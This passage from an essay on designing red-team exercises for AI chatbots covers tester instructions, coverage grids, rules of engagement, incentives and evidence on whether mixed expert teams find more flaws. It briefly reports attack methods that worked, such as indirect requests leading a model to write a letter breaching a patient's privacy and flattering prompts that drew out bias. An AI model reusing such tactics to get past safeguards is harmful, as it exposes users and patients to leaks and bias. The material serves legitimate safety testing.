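Planners can therefore write full definitions for the judges and give testers a shorter text, perhaps with a few varied examples. Microsoft similarly recommends a first round in which testers report anything that seems harmful. The planners then turn these reports into a list of harms with definitions and examples, which testers use and extend in later rounds. Testers who judge their own attempts could receive the definitions after each conversation ends. The bank's task is easier, because its definition fits in one sentence and testers need it to recognize a leak.

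The success rates also cannot show which instructions produced a better exercise. Suppose two testers each make 100 attempts. One succeeds 40 times with the same trick, while the other succeeds five times in five different ways. The second tester has a lower success rate but has given the developer more to repair. Including examples in the instructions could raise the success rate without revealing more kinds of failure, if attackers copy them. A success rate also gives a trivial failure the same weight as a dangerous one. Fewer attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded when the instructions named loss of life, but a single real success there could matter more than dozens of attacks that produce insults.

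A low rate may mean that the safeguards work. Planners choosing between two sets of instructions would do better to count the distinct, serious failures each uncovers for the same effort. Comparing rates between separate exercises raises further problems.

### Spreading the effort with a grid

A grid can keep testers from concentrating on familiar topics and easy failures. Suppose the bank later wants to test its chatbot more widely. The planners list five harms (wrong fees, bad advice on debt, leaked data, unequal treatment and help with fraud), four types of user (a new customer, a thief, someone behind on a loan and someone helping an elderly parent) and three languages (English, Spanish and Chinese). This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, or cells, so 600 sessions allow ten for each.

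A program picks a combination of settings and inserts it into a standard text. One tester might have to write in Spanish, pose as a customer behind on a loan, and try to get advice that would make the debt worse. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated instructions this way from up to five settings, including how aggressively to attack and what everyday use to imitate.

Ten sessions will usually reveal a common failure but can easily miss a rarer one. If a failure occurs in 10% of sessions, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten will show it. The planners can say more about each language, which gets 200 sessions, or each harm, which gets 120. But a problem that affects only Spanish-speaking customers in debt may go unnoticed in those larger totals.

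Grids also grow quickly. A fourth language would bring the total to 80 cells, and the bank would need 800 sessions to keep ten in each. Weidinger and colleagues point out that the number of sessions needed for a reliable result in every cell grows with the product of the number of options in each dimension.

The main drawback of a grid is that it limits testers' freedom to explore. Like any list of harms, it misses those that nobody named, and a subject expert may have to drop a promising idea because it belongs in another part of the grid. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that experts treat the assigned settings as a starting point. They also stopped at five settings because testers can keep only so many conditions in mind. Spreading effort evenly can also be wasteful. The bank has little reason to run ten sessions on whether a thief gets the wrong fee, but it might want thirty on whether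 a thief can get another customer's data.

Free exploration does not guarantee wider coverage, though. Weidinger and colleagues compared conversations from different exercises and found that those from the more open-ended ones, Anthropic's and DEF CON's, also clustered around topics such as malicious requests and personal data.

The bank could use both methods. If it gave 480 sessions to the grid, each cell would still get eight, and testers could spend the other 120 however they liked. The bank could add any new harms they found to the grid for the next round. Microsoft also suggests considering whether to swap assignments between rounds to keep testers inventive and, if so, giving them time to learn the new task.

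### Rules of engagement and time limits

Some attacks could do damage, so the instructions must tell testers where to stop. The security professionals in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) were allowed to do almost anything on a live network except take destructive actions, such as deleting data. If they found that they could take such an action, they had to document it instead. They also had to ask permission before any step more likely to cause harm than to provide value. This is a good model for testing AI agents, because the owner learns about the weakness without losing data.

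Every rule also leaves something untested. The bank's instructions forbid attacks on the login page, so the exercise cannot show whether the login is secure. Meta's cap on message length ruled out attacks that need a long set-up. Weidinger and colleagues did not let testers upload documents, although people often do this with real products. Planners should list such gaps next to the results.

An automated attacker instructed to ignore all ethical limits may be safe if it can only send text to an isolated test model. If it can run code or reach the internet, the planners should restrict its permissions rather than rely on its instructions to limit what it does.

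Other rules protect the testers. Kim and colleagues warned applicants that they might see offensive material about their own education. They screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, excluded seven and told them where to find counselling. Weidinger and colleagues designed their task with time to rest and a way to opt out.

Time limits change which attacks testers attempt. The security professionals had up to ten hours of active work over four days of access, whereas most penetration tests last one to two weeks, so a patient intruder might find weaknesses they missed. Limits on conversation length have a similar effect. Feffer and colleagues describe competitions that gave no points to attacks that exceeded a set number of turns. This rewards efficiency but discourages testers from wearing down a model's defences slowly, which a real attacker has time to do. The bank's five days seem long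 enough for testers to return to a failed idea, though nobody can know in advance how much time they will need.

### How pay and prizes steer testers

Pay varies widely. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or about $15 to $19 an hour, while the security professionals received $2,000 for ten hours, or $200 an hour. The basis for payment probably affects the findings as much as the amount. Weidinger and colleagues paid for time, at local living-wage rates, so that testers had no reason to rush. But hourly pay doesn't reward testers for pursuing difficult ideas, and some will do the minimum.

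Prizes influence which attacks testers try, as well as how hard they work. The $171,800 prize pool in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* rewarded the total number of successful attacks, speed and being first to break a target. A prize for the total encourages competitors to reuse an attack that works, while a prize for being first encourages them to try targets that nobody has broken. The organisers used several leaderboards to encourage different strategies. Without a similar mix of incentives, testers may concentrate on whatever the judge accepts most readily.

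Prizes also tempt people to break the rules. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes RitzSec, an online hacking contest that allowed some AI help but banned solutions produced entirely by AI. The organisers required written explanations from teams in line for prizes and interviewed the top teams about the hardest challenges. They also looked for the kind of invented answers that models often produce and people almost never do. They investigated suspiciously fast solutions but did not ban anyone for speed alone. They banned about a hundred teams. Red-team organisers who want to know what people can find will need similar checks.

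For its wider exercise, the bank could pay testers by the day and add a modest bonus for each serious failure that a second tester can reproduce and nobody has reported before. Testers would have a reason to look for new problems, and would still be paid for an afternoon spent on an idea that reveals no failures.

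## Why a mixed team should find more

Once the bank has settled its instructions and pay, it has to choose its six testers. They could all be security engineers, or include a debt adviser and a fraud investigator. The argument for a mixed team depends on what people try, what they notice and what they can find together.

People with different training try different things. Suppose a hospital has a chatbot that advises patients on their medicines. A software engineer might send it a very long message to see whether it loses track of the beginning. A clinician might ask what a worried patient would ask after missing two doses.

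Testers from different backgrounds also recognise different failures. To find a flaw, a tester must both provoke it and notice it. Suppose an engineer can get a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose half the time, but recognises only one dangerous dose in ten. The engineer's chance of finding that flaw is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If a clinician who recognises nine in ten also read the engineer's transcripts, the chance would rise to about 0.45.

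Finally, some failures take two kinds of knowledge to find. An engineer may know that the chatbot forgets the start of a long conversation, and a clinician may know that an allergy mentioned there would change the right answer. Working alone, neither would necessarily think to test whether the chatbot forgets the allergy. In *Making the Difference*, Page calls this kind of gain "superadditivity", meaning that tools can achieve more in combination than separately.

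### The chance that a team finds a flaw

If testers work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds a particular flaw is

> 1 − Π(1 − p)

where p is each tester's own chance of finding it, and Π means multiplying the terms for all the testers. Each 1 − p is the chance that one tester misses the flaw, so the product is the chance that everyone does.

Suppose an engineer finds each software flaw with probability 0.5 and each clinical flaw with probability 0.05, and a clinician has the reverse probabilities. Two engineers together find a given software flaw with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and a given clinical flaw with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975. An engineer and a clinician together find a given flaw of either kind with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. The table gives the average number of flaws each pair would find in a system with twenty flaws.

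| Flaws in the system | Two engineers | Engineer and clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 10 software, 10 clinical | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| 13 software, 7 clinical | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| 18 software, 2 clinical | 13.7 | 10.5 |

With ten flaws of each kind, even three engineers would find only 10.2, fewer than the mixed pair. With eighteen software flaws and two clinical ones, a second engineer is clearly the better choice if every flaw counts equally. But the two engineers will probably miss both clinical flaws, while the mixed pair finds one on average. If a clinical flaw matters at least five times as much as a software flaw, the mixed pair is the better choice.

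Mixing therefore helps when flaws are spread across fields, or when the rare ones matter most. Planners seldom know in advance how the flaws are split between fields, which is another reason to mix. In this example, the mixed pair finds 10.5 flaws whatever the split, while two engineers could find anywhere from 2 to 15.

### When testers miss the same flaws

The formula assumes that testers miss any given flaw independently of one another. This is wrong if the testers swap ideas or have all read the same guide to jailbreaks. Even when testers work in separate rooms, using each tester's average success rate in the formula can give the wrong result, because some flaws are harder to find than others.

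Software engineers faced this problem when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping that one version would work when another failed. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment from the 1980s in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Even so, groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

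In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why separately written versions of a program fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are difficult for almost everyone, so even teams that never communicate make mistakes in the same places. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods and so may find different inputs difficult. They showed that using different methods makes shared failures less likely, in theory even less likely than if the versions failed independently.

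Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to searching for faults in a single program. Let a be the chance that method A misses a particular flaw, and b the chance that method B does. Both vary from flaw to flaw. Averaged over all the flaws,

> chance that two uses of A both miss = (average of a)² + variance of a
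>
> chance that A and B both miss = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The variance measures how much flaws differ in difficulty. It is never negative, so repeating a method does worse than the averages suggest unless all flaws are equally hard. The covariance is negative if the flaws that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and then the pair does better than the averages suggest.

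In the hospital example with ten flaws of each kind, every tester misses 72.5% of the flaws on average. Multiplying two testers' average miss rates would predict that any pair finds about 9.5 of the 20 flaws. Two engineers find only 8.5 because they tend to miss the same flaws, which is the effect of the variance. The mixed pair finds 10.5 because each tester tends to find what the other misses, which makes the covariance negative.

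A negative covariance doesn't guarantee that mixing is best. With eighteen software flaws the covariance is still negative, but the clinician misses about 90% of all flaws, which is too many for mixing to be the best choice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give the same warning about choosing a very different but much less reliable method. If the methods are equally effective, including when repeated, the best plan under the model is to spread effort as evenly as possible. Five rounds of testing with three methods should be split two, two and one, rather than three, one and one.

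The 2000 paper illustrates the model with an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it. They then gave 27 checkers and 36 testers two programs, each containing eight planted faults. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, while another was missed by 28% of the testers and 81% of the checkers.

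| Pair | Expected share of faults missed |
|---|---|
| Two checkers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| One checker and one tester | 18.9% |

The mixed pair did best even though checkers were better than testers on average. It also did better than the 20.6% that multiplying the averages would give. But Littlewood and colleagues calculated these figures from the results of people working alone, so the figures leave out any gain from collaboration and any time lost to it. Sixteen planted faults are also a small sample, and the researchers had chosen faults that either method could detect.

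### Does diversity beat ability?

People often defend mixed teams with the bolder claim that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. Hong and Page (2004) made this claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* and summed it up as "diversity trumps ability".

Hong and Page (2004) ran a simulation with 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value from 0 to 100. Each problem solver was a simple program with three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. From its current point, it checked the points that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps helped. The next member of the group then continued from there, until no member could improve the result. Averaged over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached 92.6 and groups of ten randomly chosen solvers reached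 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that, under three conditions, there is some group size at which a randomly drawn group outperforms the best members of a sufficiently large random pool. The conditions are that no solver always finds the best answer, that some solver can improve on any other answer, and that one solver is better on average than all the rest. A large enough random group includes every type of solver, so it cannot get stuck. The best members of the pool are all copies of the best solver, so they get stuck wherever one copy does.

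The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called the theorem trivial. She illustrated it with six solvers picked by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and 10,000 rolls will pick the best solver at least fifty times. The theorem compares a group containing every solver, including the best, with fifty copies of the best solver. Employers don't face that choice, but someone running many copies of one automated attacker comes closer to it.

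Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published, though requiring every answer to have a different value rules it out. She then reran the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These groups did worse than a typical random group, and she concluded that the benefit came from randomness.

Others defended the result. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), called her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but valued her point about randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* argues that diversity does explain the result, and that the dispute shows diversity needs to be measured more clearly. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), say that the error in the theorem is easy to repair and that some kinds of diverse group regularly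 beat random ones. They also reran the original simulation 1,000 times, and the random group won 97.6% of the runs.

The same paper gives a better reason for caution. The values around the circle are random, so a solver that does well on one circle has no advantage on the next, and the "best" solvers are lucky rather than expert. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring values similar, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of experts typically won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes that they can't reliably show whether or when diversity beats ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions and derives an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity".

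The theorem is a poor guide to red teaming. Hong and Page's groups look for one best answer, while a red team looks for many separate flaws and keeps every one it finds. Their solvers always know whether a new answer is better, so the model leaves out cases like the engineer who overlooks a dangerous dose. The solvers are also close in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, whereas the engineer in the hospital example is ten times as likely as the clinician to find a software flaw. Skill at attacking AI systems probably carries over from one system to the next, which makes Grim and colleagues' result for experts more relevant than Hong and Page's.

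One idea from the theorem does apply, which is that a team misses only what every member misses. Planners don't need the theorem to use this idea, because it already follows from the detection formula.

### What bug bounties suggest about adding people

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for security flaws they report. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 of these schemes on the platform HackerOne. The number of bugs found grew with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a scheme with twice as many researchers yielded about 2.1 times as many bugs.

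Individual researchers quickly ran out of finds. According to the fitted curve, a researcher's tenth find in the same scheme was about 70 times rarer than a first. When the analysis counted finds across all the schemes, the tenth was only about 11 times rarer. Maillart and colleagues think each person brings particular skills and a particular mindset, and soon finds what these can reveal in one piece of software. They advise companies to spend more on recruiting newcomers than on keeping people who have already done well.

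This fits the case for varied testers, but only as indirect evidence. The study didn't measure anyone's skills, mindset or time spent searching. People may have stopped because a newer scheme offered easier bugs, and the study found that new schemes drew reports away from existing ones. The data came from reward records, which probably leave out researchers who found nothing and so make each extra person look more productive.

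Planners should not expect twice as many testers to find more than twice as many flaws. In a system with a fixed number of flaws, each additional tester of the same kind finds fewer new ones. In the hospital example, the first engineer finds 5.5 flaws, the second adds 3.0 and the third adds 1.7. The faster growth in the bounty data may have arisen because schemes that cover more software, or pay better, attract more people.

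### Discipline, life experience and method

A team can be diverse in discipline, life experience or methods of attack. Differences in discipline help most when testers need specialist knowledge to recognise a failure, as with the dangerous dose. Life experience can suggest questions that a professional wouldn't think to ask. Carlos Moreno's question at DEF CON about William H. Murray came from knowing Oklahoma's history and required no technical skill.

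Diversity of method concerns what testers do. One might build up a request over a long conversation, while another hides instructions in a document. The railway experiment supports this kind of diversity, because its participants were all computer science students and the researchers gave them different methods. Planners can get some of the same benefit cheaply by assigning different methods to similar people. Conversely, an engineer and a clinician who both paste in the same published jailbreak gain little from their different backgrounds.

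Hong and Page distinguish identity diversity, which includes differences in demographics, culture and training, from functional diversity, which means differences in how people understand and tackle a problem. Their results concern only functional diversity, so someone choosing a team should ask what each candidate would try or notice that the others wouldn't. For the bank, a fraud investigator might know how thieves talk their way past human staff, while a third security engineer might repeat what the first two had tried.

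### What mixing costs

Mixed teams don't always do better in practice. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* notes that studies of real groups have found both benefits and harms from diversity. Hong and Page acknowledge that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust. Exercises on AI systems give more direct evidence about red teams.

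Coordination takes more time as a team grows. *The more the merrier?* adds that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems where a right answer is hard to demonstrate. Subtly bad advice about debt, for example, is harder to demonstrate than a leaked bank balance. Testers can avoid much of the coordination by working alone and pooling their results, but they may then miss flaws that take two kinds of knowledge to find.

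A compromise is to let specialists work among themselves before they join the others. A simulation in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) gives this some support. Mixing people of different abilities worked best throughout, but in the long run it was better to keep people with similar knowledge together, because this preserved the differences between groups. A two-hour exercise is probably too short for that long-run benefit to matter.

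Training also takes time away from testing. A clinician may need a day to learn how the chatbot works and how to record a finding, and an engineer may need to learn which medical errors matter. If the lost time lowered each one's chance of finding a flaw in their own field from 0.5 to below about 0.39, the mixed pair would do worse than two engineers who needed no training, even with ten flaws of each kind.

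Experts may also be poor attackers. Maillart and colleagues describe the hacker's mindset as a talent for imagining uses a program's designers never intended. Clinicians, for example, spend their careers trying to get safe answers, and may stop as soon as the chatbot gives one. Pairing them with an experienced attacker can help, but the attacker then has less time to look for software flaws.

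## What exercises with mixed teams have found

Several organisations have had mixed teams test AI systems, and their reports describe many failures that seem to take specialist knowledge to spot. Those failures alone do not show that mixing helps. That would require a comparison with a uniform team of the same size and skill, given the same time, and most of these exercises had no uniform team. Weidinger and colleagues (2024) came closest to a controlled comparison. They found that judges' backgrounds affected which replies they rated as harmful, but found no clear effect of attackers' backgrounds.

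### Doctors and engineers at the same table

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop for 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. Each table had at least one clinical expert and one computer scientist. The organisers asked for requests a doctor might really make, such as summarising a patient's notes or suggesting a treatment, and supplied invented notes. They ruled out crude provocations, such as telling the model that it was a racist doctor.

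The participants wrote 376 prompts. The researchers ran each one through three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later through GPT-4o, which produced 1,504 replies. Two medical students checked each reply, and a third settled disagreements. They classed 303 replies (20.1%) as inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate, biased or careless with private information. About half of these contained inaccurate or invented statements. GPT-3.5 properly handled 81 prompts that drew an inappropriate reply from a later version.

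Many of the errors were subtle. One patient's notes listed a caesarean section among past operations, but the model stated that she had never been pregnant. When asked for references to support its advice on pain, GPT-4.0 cited three real papers that had little to do with that advice. Another version ruled out one type of heart attack because the patient's heart tracing looked normal, although the sign of it can take hours to show on a tracing. A careful engineer could have caught the first error, and anyone with time to look up the papers could have caught the second, but the third probably needed a clinician.

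Chang and colleagues observed that people with medical backgrounds contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, while technical participants suggested ways of phrasing requests that tested the models' limits. Indirect requests worked particularly well. A model asked whether a doctor may leave a patient's information in a public place would answer no, but GPT-4.0 drafted a letter telling a man he had brain cancer after the user explained that it would go in the lobby of his workplace. Medical and technical knowledge may have combined here to produce a finding that neither would have produced alone, but it is hard to be sure because Chang and colleagues do not say who thought of each prompt.

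### Which failures needed a clinician?

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar workshop from August 2024. The 46 participants, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds, worked for about two hours in 12 groups of three to five. In each group a clinician described their daily work, and the others helped think of ways a chatbot might fit into it. The group then asked any of four models realistic questions and looked for answers that could harm a patient. The organisers assumed that users would mean well, so nobody played an attacker.

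The groups reported 32 prompts that led to failures. Balazadeh and colleagues argue that clinicians can identify problems that developers without medical training may miss. Their argument is convincing for some of the failures and less so for others.

| What the model did | What a tester needed in order to notice |
|---|---|
| Suggested a knee replacement for a 79-year-old whose symptoms pointed to a nerve problem or an inflamed bursa | Clinical judgement |
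| Named lack of oxygen as the likeliest reason for fainting before a plane lands | Knowledge of how common each cause is |
| Took a misspelt eye symptom, "metamorphosia", for "metamorphosis" and wrote about caterpillars | The correct medical term |
| Assumed that a patient's missing liver score was low, then ranked two transplant candidates on that basis | Careful reading |
| Described how surgery had straightened a spine, from "before" and "after" X-rays that were the same image | Nothing medical, since the tester had uploaded the image twice |

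A tester without medical training could have seen what was wrong with the X-ray answer, but might never have thought of the test. Neither workshop asked engineers to review the replies on their own, so nobody knows how many of these failures they would have missed.

Two to four months later, the researchers ran the prompts again. Of 37 combinations of prompt and model that had failed at the workshop, 27 failed again in the same way. The other ten are a reason for caution when comparing teams, since one team may get credit for a failure that another would not have seen with the same prompt, either because the model's answers vary or because the company has changed the model.

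The number of failures also depends on who looks for them. Balazadeh and colleagues counted only the failures that the groups noticed and chose to report. At the larger workshop, reviewers read every reply from four models, and 178 of the 376 prompts produced at least one inappropriate reply. The difference between 178 and 32 is therefore very weak evidence of which workshop had the better testers.

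### Risks that general safety lists leave out

Subject experts can also change what counts as a failure. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) lists risks for the industry that reflect the concerns of investment firms, the banks and brokers that serve them, and technology vendors. It recommends working with subject experts when a risk is hard to define or takes a lot of knowledge to understand. The right response also depends on the firm. A catastrophic risk may need a repair, while managers may accept a smaller risk.

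General safety lists tend to focus on harms such as hate speech, violence and dangerous instructions. If a bank's chatbot told a customer to put her savings into one company's shares, the reply would contain nothing offensive but could break the rules on financial advice. Security engineers might overlook it, whereas a compliance officer would probably report it.

This affects how researchers should compare teams. If they score every team against a general list of harms, the compliance officer's best findings will not count, and a mixed team may look no better than a uniform one. If they use the compliance officer's list, they favour the team that includes the officer. People from every relevant field need to agree on a definition of failure before testing starts.

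### Cultural bias in nine countries

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, ran an exercise on cultural bias in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries travelled to Singapore to test four models. Their fields included linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. They worked in English and in their own languages, without knowing which model they were using.

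Before the event, the experts used online workshops to decide which biases mattered most in each country. The organisers started from a benchmark written for the United States, but priorities varied by country. Participants from India asked to test for caste bias, which the benchmark does not cover, while those from South Korea ranked physical appearance among their top three concerns. The Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country tends to work against the young.

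The experts had to write as ordinary users would. In one sample prompt, a user doubted that the company should keep a colleague who might soon become pregnant, and asked how to raise this with the boss. Testers flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of these flags. Flattering generalisations were especially effective. For instance, asking which South Korean province has the prettiest people produced a biased answer.

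About 86% of the accepted failures took only one message. This may reflect the scoring as well as how easy it is to provoke bias, because testers earned three points for a failure after one message and only one point if it took three. Of the accepted failures, 69% were in regional languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' own language skills played a part. Readers would need the number of attempts in each language to calculate success rates.

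A second round that December was open to the public online. Participants came from seven of the nine countries and looked for the same kinds of bias, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*.

| | Experts, in person | Public, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Replies flagged | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Failures accepted | 1,335 | 1,887 |
| Share of flagged replies accepted | 60.4% | 60.8% |
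| Accepted failures per participant | 24.7 | 6.1 |

The experts produced four times as many accepted failures per person as members of the public, but the comparison is not fair. The experts had attended the workshops and had come to Singapore specially to test the models, while members of the public could log in at any time over twelve days, and some may have made only a few attempts. Annotators accepted almost the same share of flagged replies in both rounds, so members of the public who flagged a reply seem to have been about as good as the experts at recognising bias in their own culture. Perhaps living in a country matters more for this task than studying it, although the exercise did not test that and had no outsiders to compare with either group.

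IMDA has since run another exercise with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), the exercise tested AI applications for data leaks rather than bias.

A team selected for skill can still be diverse. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes a 2024 US exercise that was open to any adult resident and enrolled 457 people. Their tasks included trying to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. The organisers recruited testers for a follow-up event from the 30 highest scorers, and those recruits still came from a broad range of disciplines and cultures. The paper argues for diverse teams but does not report results by type of tester.

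### When testers are the targets of a stereotype

Kim and colleagues explored the idea that the people who best understand a prejudice may be those who have experienced it. Their 20 participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as less capable than graduates of universities in the capital. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express this prejudice.

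They made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. They based many prompts on their own lives. One participant, a private tutor, had heard from older students that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The participant asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then gossips about the tutor to a friend. The chatbot added its own insult, that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence.

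The most common harmful behaviour was less obvious. In 35 cases the chatbot assumed that regional universities were inferior. Participants also objected when it described discrimination as a fact of life that graduates must overcome by themselves. Someone who had never faced the prejudice might have thought such replies were sensible advice.

Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply between the start and end of the testing task. They became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant said that the chatbot seemed to be saying what other people secretly thought. Another, whose attacks all failed, felt ashamed of trying so hard to make the chatbot call their own group inferior.

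Even so, most participants viewed the experience positively and were willing to do it again. Fourteen wanted more time. Some were proud of exposing the bias or felt they were protecting others. Several said they would trust chatbots less in future.

Participants believed that outsiders could not have asked the same searching follow-up questions. This may be true, but no outsiders took part, and the participants judged their own success. The lack of a comparison group also makes the distress hard to interpret, since reading abuse about any group might upset people. Kim and colleagues did not follow participants for longer, so they cannot tell how long the effects lasted. Planners who recruit people to test for prejudice against themselves therefore risk causing them measurable distress, though nobody has measured whether they test better than outsiders.

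### Do insiders attack or judge differently?

Weidinger and colleagues had tested part of this idea two years earlier. In January 2024, 225 people in the United States held 8,360 conversations with a Google chatbot, following generated instructions that the researchers call STAR. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. The researchers planned for members of the group to carry out half of the attacks on it and outsiders the other half.

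Members of the targeted group normally judged the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, because the researchers counted personal experience as expertise. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged conversations in their own fields. To test whether matching judges to conversations made a difference, the researchers also gave some of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes to judges from outside the group.

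| | Members of the group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Judgements that a reply broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% |
| Judgements that a reply broke the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% |

Only one of these four differences, the one for judging hate speech, was statistically significant. Members of a group were not clearly better at attacking the chatbot. The six-percentage-point gap for breaking any rule could be real, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if there were no true difference. Stereotypes about race and gender are also widely known in the United States, so outsiders could use them too. Insiders might have a greater advantage with a prejudice that few others know about.

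The judges also differed in what they objected to, not only in how often they found a violation. Members of a group were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which had been easy to provoke in the Asian exercise. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot left a user's offensive remark unchallenged. This suggests that a panel with both kinds of judge would notice more than either kind alone, which supports mixing judges more than relying only on matched ones.

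The comparison has weaknesses. Only 17% of the conversations had judges from both groups, so the two groups mostly rated different material. The paper also gives two figures for how often outsiders found a violation across both rules, 30% in the text and 39% in a table. The results for the separate rules fit 39% better, and that figure leaves a gap of 6 percentage points with members' 45%, rather than 15. There was also no independent standard to check the ratings against, so a judge who found more violations was not necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues also make a moral argument, which does not depend on who finds more violations, that the people a remark affects have a better claim to decide whether it is offensive.

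Their way of handling disagreement is useful for any mixed panel. Two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third judge read both explanations and then gave a separate rating. The researchers kept all three ratings, not just the majority view. The third judges usually saw merit on both sides, and their explanations showed which terms in the rules were unclear, such as whether describing a stereotype amounts to promoting it. Overall agreement was only moderate, at 0.50, where 1 would be perfect.

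Assigning groups systematically also revealed a pattern that freer testing could easily have missed. The chatbot was not significantly more likely to produce stereotypes about one race or one gender than another, but in an exploratory analysis it was more likely to produce them about women of colour than about white men.

More recent work applies the idea of matched judges to places and languages. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark covering several cultures, three bilingual people who have lived in the place concerned rate each reply. They score safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so a reply can do well on the first and badly on the second. For the Korean questions, the judges were nine research partners who know the language and culture well but are not independent of the project, because they also co-wrote the paper.

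### Have mixed teams been shown to find more?

These exercises do not show that a mixed team finds more than a uniform team of equal size, time and skill. The two medical workshops and the copyright exercise at Dana-Farber used only mixed teams. The attacker comparison in STAR was fairly well controlled, but the attackers worked alone and were compared by race and gender rather than profession. The instruction experiment by Feffer and colleagues used automated attackers and held expertise fixed.

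Later papers sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. Kim and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues as showing that medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked, but no technical team worked separately at the workshop they cite. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review of other studies, likewise claims that varied expertise helps detect models' hallucinations more comprehensively. A reader who sees the claim in several papers could easily think that several experiments support it.

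There is still a reasonable case for mixed teams. The detection formula shows how mixing could help, and the medical workshops turned up errors that an engineer would probably not recognise. This justifies having a clinician read the transcripts when a chatbot gives medical advice, but it doesn't show how many clinicians to include when the budget covers six testers.

### A trial that would settle it

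Researchers could answer the question for the hospital's medicines chatbot with a randomised trial:

1. Recruit engineers and clinicians, and measure each person's testing skill on a different chatbot.
2. Assign them at random to pairs of three types (two engineers, two clinicians, or one of each), keeping the average skill within each profession similar across the types.
3. Give every pair the same instructions, pay and hours with an unchanging version of the chatbot. Any training counts towards those hours.
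4. Have a panel of clinicians and engineers read every transcript without knowing who produced it, repeat each apparent failure and remove duplicates.
5. Count the distinct, serious failures in each pair's transcripts, and then count how many of these the pair reported.

The two counts would show whether the pairs differ in provoking failures, in noticing them, or both. If mixed pairs provoked no more failures but reported more of them, the hospital could let engineers do the testing and pay clinicians only to read the results. A fourth type of pair, an engineer and a clinician who work apart and pool their findings, would show whether collaboration is worth the time it takes.

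The trial would have to be large. In the earlier example with ten flaws of each kind, two engineers found 8.5 flaws on average and a mixed pair found 10.5. If the number found by pairs of the same type has a standard deviation of 3, the researchers would need about 36 pairs of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting that two-flaw difference at the usual 5% significance level. That means 216 people for three types, or 288 with the fourth. If the true difference were only one flaw, they would need about four times as many people.

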